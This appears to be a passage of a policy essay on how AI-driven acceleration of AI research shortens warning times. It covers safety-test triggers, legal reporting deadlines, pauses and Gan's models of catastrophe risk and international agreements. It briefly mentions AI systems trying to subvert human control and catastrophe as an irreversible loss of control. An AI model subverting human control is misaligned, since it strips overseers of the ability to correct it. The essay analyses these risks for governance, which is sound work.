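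The two positions are therefore more compatible than they look. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is most persuasive for harms that require many people to change how they work, and DeepMind's is most persuasive for remedies that consist of research. The hardest cases are harms that can happen without such changes but whose remedies depend on them. An engineered pandemic would be one, and an attack on hospitals or power stations that can't easily update their software might be another.

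### Acceleration as a warning

As the multiplier rises, every other warning leaves less time to respond, so the rise itself might serve as a warning. Chan and colleagues propose that companies report to governments and outside auditors signs that an intelligence explosion is starting, such as AI's share of research contributions.

The doubling example shows how early such an alarm would have to go off. Suppose a danger arrives after ten effective years of research. The table gives the calendar time left when the multiplier reaches each of three possible thresholds. The last column allows 78 days for measuring the multiplier, the time METR spent on its study of Anthropic.

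| Multiplier at which the alarm goes off | Months until the danger | Months left after a 78-day study |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.2 | 13.7 |
| 4 | 7.6 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 3.2 | 0.7 |

If people take six months to respond, an alarm at 2 would leave them enough time, but an alarm at 4 would already be too late by the time the study finished. Continuous reporting would remove most of the 78 days.

Averaging over a year adds more delay. When the multiplier in the example reaches 4, its average over the previous 12 months is about 2.5. Shorter periods would give a more current figure, but each would contain fewer new models and more noise.

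A low threshold also makes false alarms more likely. An alarm based only on the pace of capabilities might well have gone off in 2024, when scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising faster even though AI was doing very little AI research. A useful alarm would need to isolate AI's contribution, which METR could only guess at even with Anthropic's confidential data.

Even a correct alarm would not show officials which danger was coming. When a model fails a safety test for biological skills, they know to look at vaccines and laboratory supplies. When the alarm is a multiplier of 2, they learn only roughly how much less time they will have once a more specific sign appears. This is enough to justify work that is useful against many dangers, such as rehearsing emergency decisions or making sure that someone monitors the inbox at weekends.

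## Safety checks, deadlines and pauses set by date or by research progress

Safety rules already use both calendar time and research progress. AI companies have promised to test their models every few months, or after every set increase in effective compute. Laws give companies a fixed number of days to report an accident. A pause can end on a given date or once researchers have solved a problem. The choice matters little until the progress multiplier rises. A year's worth of research then takes less than a calendar year, and the two measures can give very different deadlines.

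### Tests after a set amount of progress

According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, the company used to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute. It also tested them every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools. In October 2024 it extended the three months to six because the shorter schedule had pushed teams to test often instead of thoroughly. It set this interval by calendar time because it had no good measure of how much fine-tuning and better tools improved the models.

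OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough. The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, a k-fold increase takes ln k / ln g years. In Anthropic's example of a baseline year, computing power and algorithmic efficiency both triple, so effective compute grows ninefold. The table shows how often each trigger would require tests at that pace and at faster ones.

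| Increase that triggers tests | Baseline pace | Twice the pace | Ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold (OpenAI, 2023) | 3.8 months | 1.9 months | 12 days |
| Fourfold (Anthropic, until 2026) | 7.6 months | 3.8 months | 23 days |
| Sixfold (Google DeepMind, 2024) | 9.8 months | 4.9 months | 30 days |

A trigger set by research progress limits how much a model can improve between tests, however fast research becomes. But tests also take calendar time. At twice the baseline pace, Anthropic's old trigger would require tests almost as often as the three-month schedule the company had abandoned. At ten times the pace, a new round would be due every 23 days, probably before the last one had finished.

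A company could solve this by stopping research during each round. Suppose a round takes 78 days, as METR's study of Anthropic did. At ten times the baseline pace, 23 days of research followed by 78 days of testing would produce 230 days of baseline progress. The overall pace would be only 2.3 times the baseline, and with the same amount of progress between rounds, it could never exceed about three times, however fast the research became. Because the tests would limit the pace, companies would have a strong incentive to shorten them.

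### Reports on a fixed schedule

All three companies have since moved away from fixed multiples of effective compute. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, calls for tests when a new or changed deployment might reach a dangerous level of capability. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework to cover training as well as deployment. In the 2025 versions of its framework, Google DeepMind promises regular tests but omits the earlier figures.

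Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since 8 July 2026, requires a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic must also publish an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. For a model it uses only internally, it must do so within 30 days of determining that the model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Research progress therefore affects when the 30 days begin, but the period is the same length however fast research moves.

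A fixed schedule gives staff and reviewers time to work, but more research happens between reports as the multiplier rises. At a multiplier of 2.1, the figure implied by METR's central estimate for Anthropic, about a year's worth of software research happens in six months, and at a multiplier of 24, twelve years' worth does.

Outside review adds to the delay. Anthropic's August report covered the models the company had on 15 July. METR published its review of the section on automated research on 5 November, 113 days after that date. At a multiplier of 2.1, those 113 days amount to about eight months of software research. METR's separate study of the company's pace covered newer models, but the formal review covered a generation that Anthropic had already improved on.

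A company can avoid some of these problems by setting both a date and a research milestone for each test, and running the test at whichever comes first. The test then happens by the set date even if progress is slow, and earlier if progress is fast. But the test still takes just as long to run, so the company has to decide whether to pause research until it finishes.

### A threshold for the pace itself

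Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. The threshold is met only if the company sees or expects two years of progress at the baseline rate in a single year. In the policy's example, effective compute grows 81-fold in a year instead of ninefold. It must also be plausible that automation is substantially responsible for the doubled pace, and the trend must point to further acceleration.

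Anthropic clarified in July that a multiplier of 2 is not enough by itself to trigger the rule, because progress may be no faster than before if new ideas are also getting harder to find. This is reasonable for a rule meant to detect the start of an explosion, but it means that AI could take over much of the research without triggering the rule. Progress might then accelerate quickly if ideas stopped getting harder to find.

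Research can continue after the threshold is crossed, but an outside review is required if Anthropic has removed so much from the public report that readers can't judge the risk. Anthropic promises to delay development until it can make a strong case for safety, but only if it has a significant lead or its competitors can already make such a case. It argues that if careful companies paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

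Shortly before METR published its findings, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatic acceleration, according to the blog Hyperdimensional. Such uncertainty makes a rule based on progress harder to apply than one based on dates, because people can disagree about whether a progress threshold has been met but not about whether six months have passed.

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) suggest tracking, among other things, how researchers spend their time, how companies divide spending between staff and computing power, and how often AI systems try to subvert human control. They recommend using several measures together because no single one tracks automation well. Governments could collect the more sensitive figures confidentially.

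### Deadlines in law

Reporting laws mostly use calendar time. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act gives large AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, they must also send summaries to the state of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours for incident reports.

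Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for some other serious harms. They must also update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

Even at a multiplier of 24, only 72 days' worth of research would happen within New York's 72 hours. The six-monthly updates are much more vulnerable to acceleration. A short reporting deadline can't help with an incident nobody has noticed, because the clock starts only when the company learns of it. OpenAI took at least 29 days to report the Medicare break-in after recording it, which was longer than any of these incident deadlines, though the break-in might not have counted as serious enough under every rule.

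Chan and colleagues find that existing rules either poorly cover companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify which measurements to report. A company could therefore meet every deadline for reporting incidents without governments knowing that its research had become ten times faster.

The EU's AI Act also has a trigger based on computing power, requiring a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks once a model's training passes 10²⁵ calculations. The threshold counts calculations rather than effective compute, so better algorithms let companies reach the same capability below it. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a model that now needs 10²⁵ calculations will need a tenth as many in about two years, or in about one year if software research runs twice as fast.

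### What a pause buys

If research would otherwise have continued at a multiplier of m, a pause of length T defers m × T of effective research but gives people and institutions only T of calendar time. At a multiplier of 24, a one-month pause defers two years of effective research while giving a parliament one month.

A pause can make a warning usable by adding calendar time between the sign and the danger. If the sign comes W effective months before the danger and people need L months to respond, the pause has to last at least

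T = L − W/m

whenever the result is positive. The table uses a warning of 12 effective months and a response lag of six months, none of which AI can shorten.

| Multiplier | Months of warning without a pause | Pause needed | Research deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | none | none |
| 4 | 3 | 3 months | 1 year |
| 12 | 1 | 5 months | 5 years |
| 24 | 0.5 | 5.5 months | 11 years |

As the multiplier rises, the required pause approaches the full response lag, because the warning provides almost no time. The amount of deferred research keeps growing. At a multiplier of 24, a 5.5-month pause defers 11 years of research. If research then resumes at the same pace, its results arrive 5.5 months late, including any new drug a patient is waiting for. But the laboratory would fall 11 years of research behind a rival that kept working at that multiplier.

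A limit on pace could achieve the same result as a pause. Keeping the multiplier at 2 or below would be enough for the warning in the table. Chan and colleagues similarly propose that governments consider limiting how much capabilities can increase within a given period. Such a limit uses both measures of time, so regulators would need a reliable way to measure progress.

The arithmetic assumes that all research stops. OpenAI's two-week pause in 2026 applied only to reinforcement learning on models it meant to deploy, so even at a multiplier of 2 it deferred less than four weeks of research. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until it had gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller runs. A pause that depends on evidence can last as long as the safety work takes, but the company has to judge when the evidence is good enough.

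### Chips accumulate during a pause

Research may not resume at its old pace. If a company keeps adding chips during a pause, it can run more experiments afterwards. The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models this for a laboratory that has just fully automated coding. Capability F rises from 0 at that point to 1, where AI dominates top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks:

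dF/dt = φ(F) · (x · K)^ε

K is the laboratory's computing power and x is the share it uses to improve capabilities. The function φ(F) is the research speedup from better AI, and it rises tenfold over the period. Gan sets ε at one half, so four times as much computing power doubles the pace. Computing power doubles every six months whatever the laboratory does. At full speed, the laboratory uses half of its computing power for capability research and reaches the end in 18 months.

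If it starts a year late, it has four times as many chips. It can then follow the full-speed path with one eighth of its computing power instead of one half, reaching every milestone exactly a year late. This frees three eighths of its computing power for safety research.

But the laboratory could also go back to using half of its chips for capability research. By Gan's equation, the remaining development after a pause of τ months would then take

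12 · log₂(1 + 1.83 · 2^(−τ/12)) months

After a 12-month pause at the start, development would take 11.2 months instead of 18, so the laboratory would finish only 5.2 months late. A six-month pause would delay the finish by 2.4 months. People would have the full pause to prepare, but warnings that came after it would leave them less time. To preserve the full delay, a regulator also has to limit the pace of development after the pause.

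These results depend on how fast computing power grows. If it doubled once a year instead of twice, a laboratory starting a year late would need a quarter of its chips, rather than an eighth, to replay the path. A long pause might also slow this growth by making investors less willing to pay for new chips, an effect that Gan's model does not include.

### What researchers do with the extra time

A pause is more useful if researchers spend it on safety. In Gan's model, the monthly hazard of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI, is

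[h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] · e^(−S)

The first term in the brackets is the danger of having a system at a given level in use, which accumulates with calendar time. The second is the danger of advancing to a stronger system, which accumulates with progress. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both. In this model, slowing down without gaining safety knowledge would increase the total danger, because dangerous systems would be in use for longer.

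Gan asks whether a regulator could guarantee that the monthly hazard never exceeds a cap of close to 1% and that no milestone is delayed by more than 12 months. The AI Futures Project had proposed a 1% cap and estimated that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Without more safety knowledge, the final system would be 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so researchers would have to halve the hazard almost six times. If each halving takes 2.9 months with all chips devoted to safety, the work would take about 17 of the 30 months that the delay limit allows.

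Keeping both promises is therefore impossible if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes. He finds a strategy that needs at most 21% more productivity than this minimum. The laboratory first puts all its computing power into safety, then replays the full-speed path and uses the spare chips for more safety research. At the lowest productivity at which this strategy works, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%.

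In that case, customers lose all of the value of the laboratory's services for the first two years, which is 13% of the value over five years. This version is hard to believe because a company with no customers for two years could hardly pay for computing power that doubles every six months. Another version needs only 7.5 months of learning at the productivity Gan fitted to the AI Futures Project's judgments, and customers lose 4.1% of the five-year value.

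The 75% probability and the 18-month development time are judgments by the AI Futures Project, and Gan treats them as a scenario, not as estimates. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. The model assumes that lessons from weaker systems will help with stronger ones. If those lessons lose their value, a guarantee requires more productive research. The comparison between rules is more useful than the 8% figure.

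Rules that fix how a company uses its chips make the timing of development predictable but leave the danger uncertain. Under a cap on danger, the timing is uncertain instead, because development has to wait if safety research goes badly. The AI Futures Project's proposals include both kinds of rule. One proposal would let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. Unlike a requirement to report every six months, this rule becomes stricter as progress speeds up, because a nine-month-old model is then further behind the newest one.

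### Pauses between rivals

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies the same approach to two countries that agree to pause. The follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. Most of its early progress comes from copying the leader, which gets harder as the gap closes.

Both countries' computing power keeps growing during the pause, so either could advance faster if it secretly broke the agreement. After 24 months, the follower could catch up in 5.7 months instead of 12, even though the capability gap would be the same. With sixteen times as many chips, the follower does its own research four times as fast, but copying doesn't speed up in the same way.

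The countries therefore have less and less time to detect cheating and respond. To keep deterring it, they have to spend more on monitoring, and eventually the monitoring costs more than they gain from the agreement. In Gan's example this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost makes it unworkable from the start. If both countries also do verified safety research, the agreement lasts 25.5 months.

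Even the longest of these is much shorter than the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, which would run from 2035 to 2040. Gan's dates depend heavily on the benefits he assumes for each country. He also assumes the leader would always need 12 months of secret progress to gain a decisive advantage. If that time shrank too, the agreement would fail sooner. A limit on adding chips would slow the process, but countries would also have to verify that limit.

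In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) finds that three competing laboratories would complete in 18 months the same development that would take 69 months under a rule that bound them all and served their joint interests. One laboratory slowing down alone would achieve much less than the shared rule, because its rivals would only partly slow down in response.

Cutting the share of computing power that a laboratory uses for capability research from 50% to 25% delays the end of development by only about four months. By Gan's formula, stretching development to 69 months means setting that share at about 0.06% while total computing power grows nearly 2,900-fold. The common rule is therefore close to a complete pause, and companies seem unlikely to keep buying chips at that rate under it.

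### Proposals and objections

NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September 2026 urging companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He argued that slowing down could give researchers another year or two to work on alignment, testing and understanding how models function. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported his call. Anthropic also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

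A year or two would be long enough for much of the response to a warning, such as preparing emergency powers or fixing insecure software, but not for repeating the five-year process behind Europe's AI Act. Chan and colleagues therefore also recommend preparing in advance to slow research. They suggest developing ways to pause particular research work in data centres, tools for checking whether companies and countries keep to an agreement, and safety conditions for further development.

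Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could let a government use these powers to slow every company except one it favoured. Preparing measures early gives legislators time to add safeguards against such abuse, whereas an emergency law written in a few weeks might lack them.

Dean Ball, a policy writer who works at OpenAI, objects to restricting the use of AI in AI research on Hyperdimensional, where he writes in a personal capacity. He distinguishes weak recursion, in which a technology helps people make better versions of it, from strong recursion, in which it plans and builds its successor by itself. Railways are an example of weak recursion because they carried materials for building more railways. Ball accepts METR's findings as good evidence of weak recursion at Anthropic but sees almost no evidence of strong recursion.

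Ball argues that a ban on weak recursion would sacrifice advances in medicine and materials and take away tools that safety researchers need. He supports keeping people in control of AI development, along with embedded evaluators, audits and public reports of dangerous incidents. He also worries about how restrictions would affect economic growth and competition with other countries.

Ball's argument is strong against a complete ban but weaker against limits on pace, because the time people have to respond depends on how fast capabilities rise, not on whether a person or an AI system chose the research goals. He thinks weak recursion could bring faster progress over the next year or so than anything seen before. If so, the warning time could become too short to be useful even while people were still directing the research.

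The American government has been unwilling to slow AI development. President Donald Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with Amodei's call, according to The Indian Express. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit the speed of development or set penalties. Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race in his model, because each company would still gain as much by going faster.

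Audits could still reduce the danger at a given speed. In Gan's model, making every laboratory spend a quarter of its computing power on safety lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%. The common rule on speed lowers it to about 4%. The size of that difference depends on his assumptions about the race and safety research. A government that rejects a slowdown now could also develop the means to impose one later, since Chan and colleagues' measures would take effect only if the evidence justified them.
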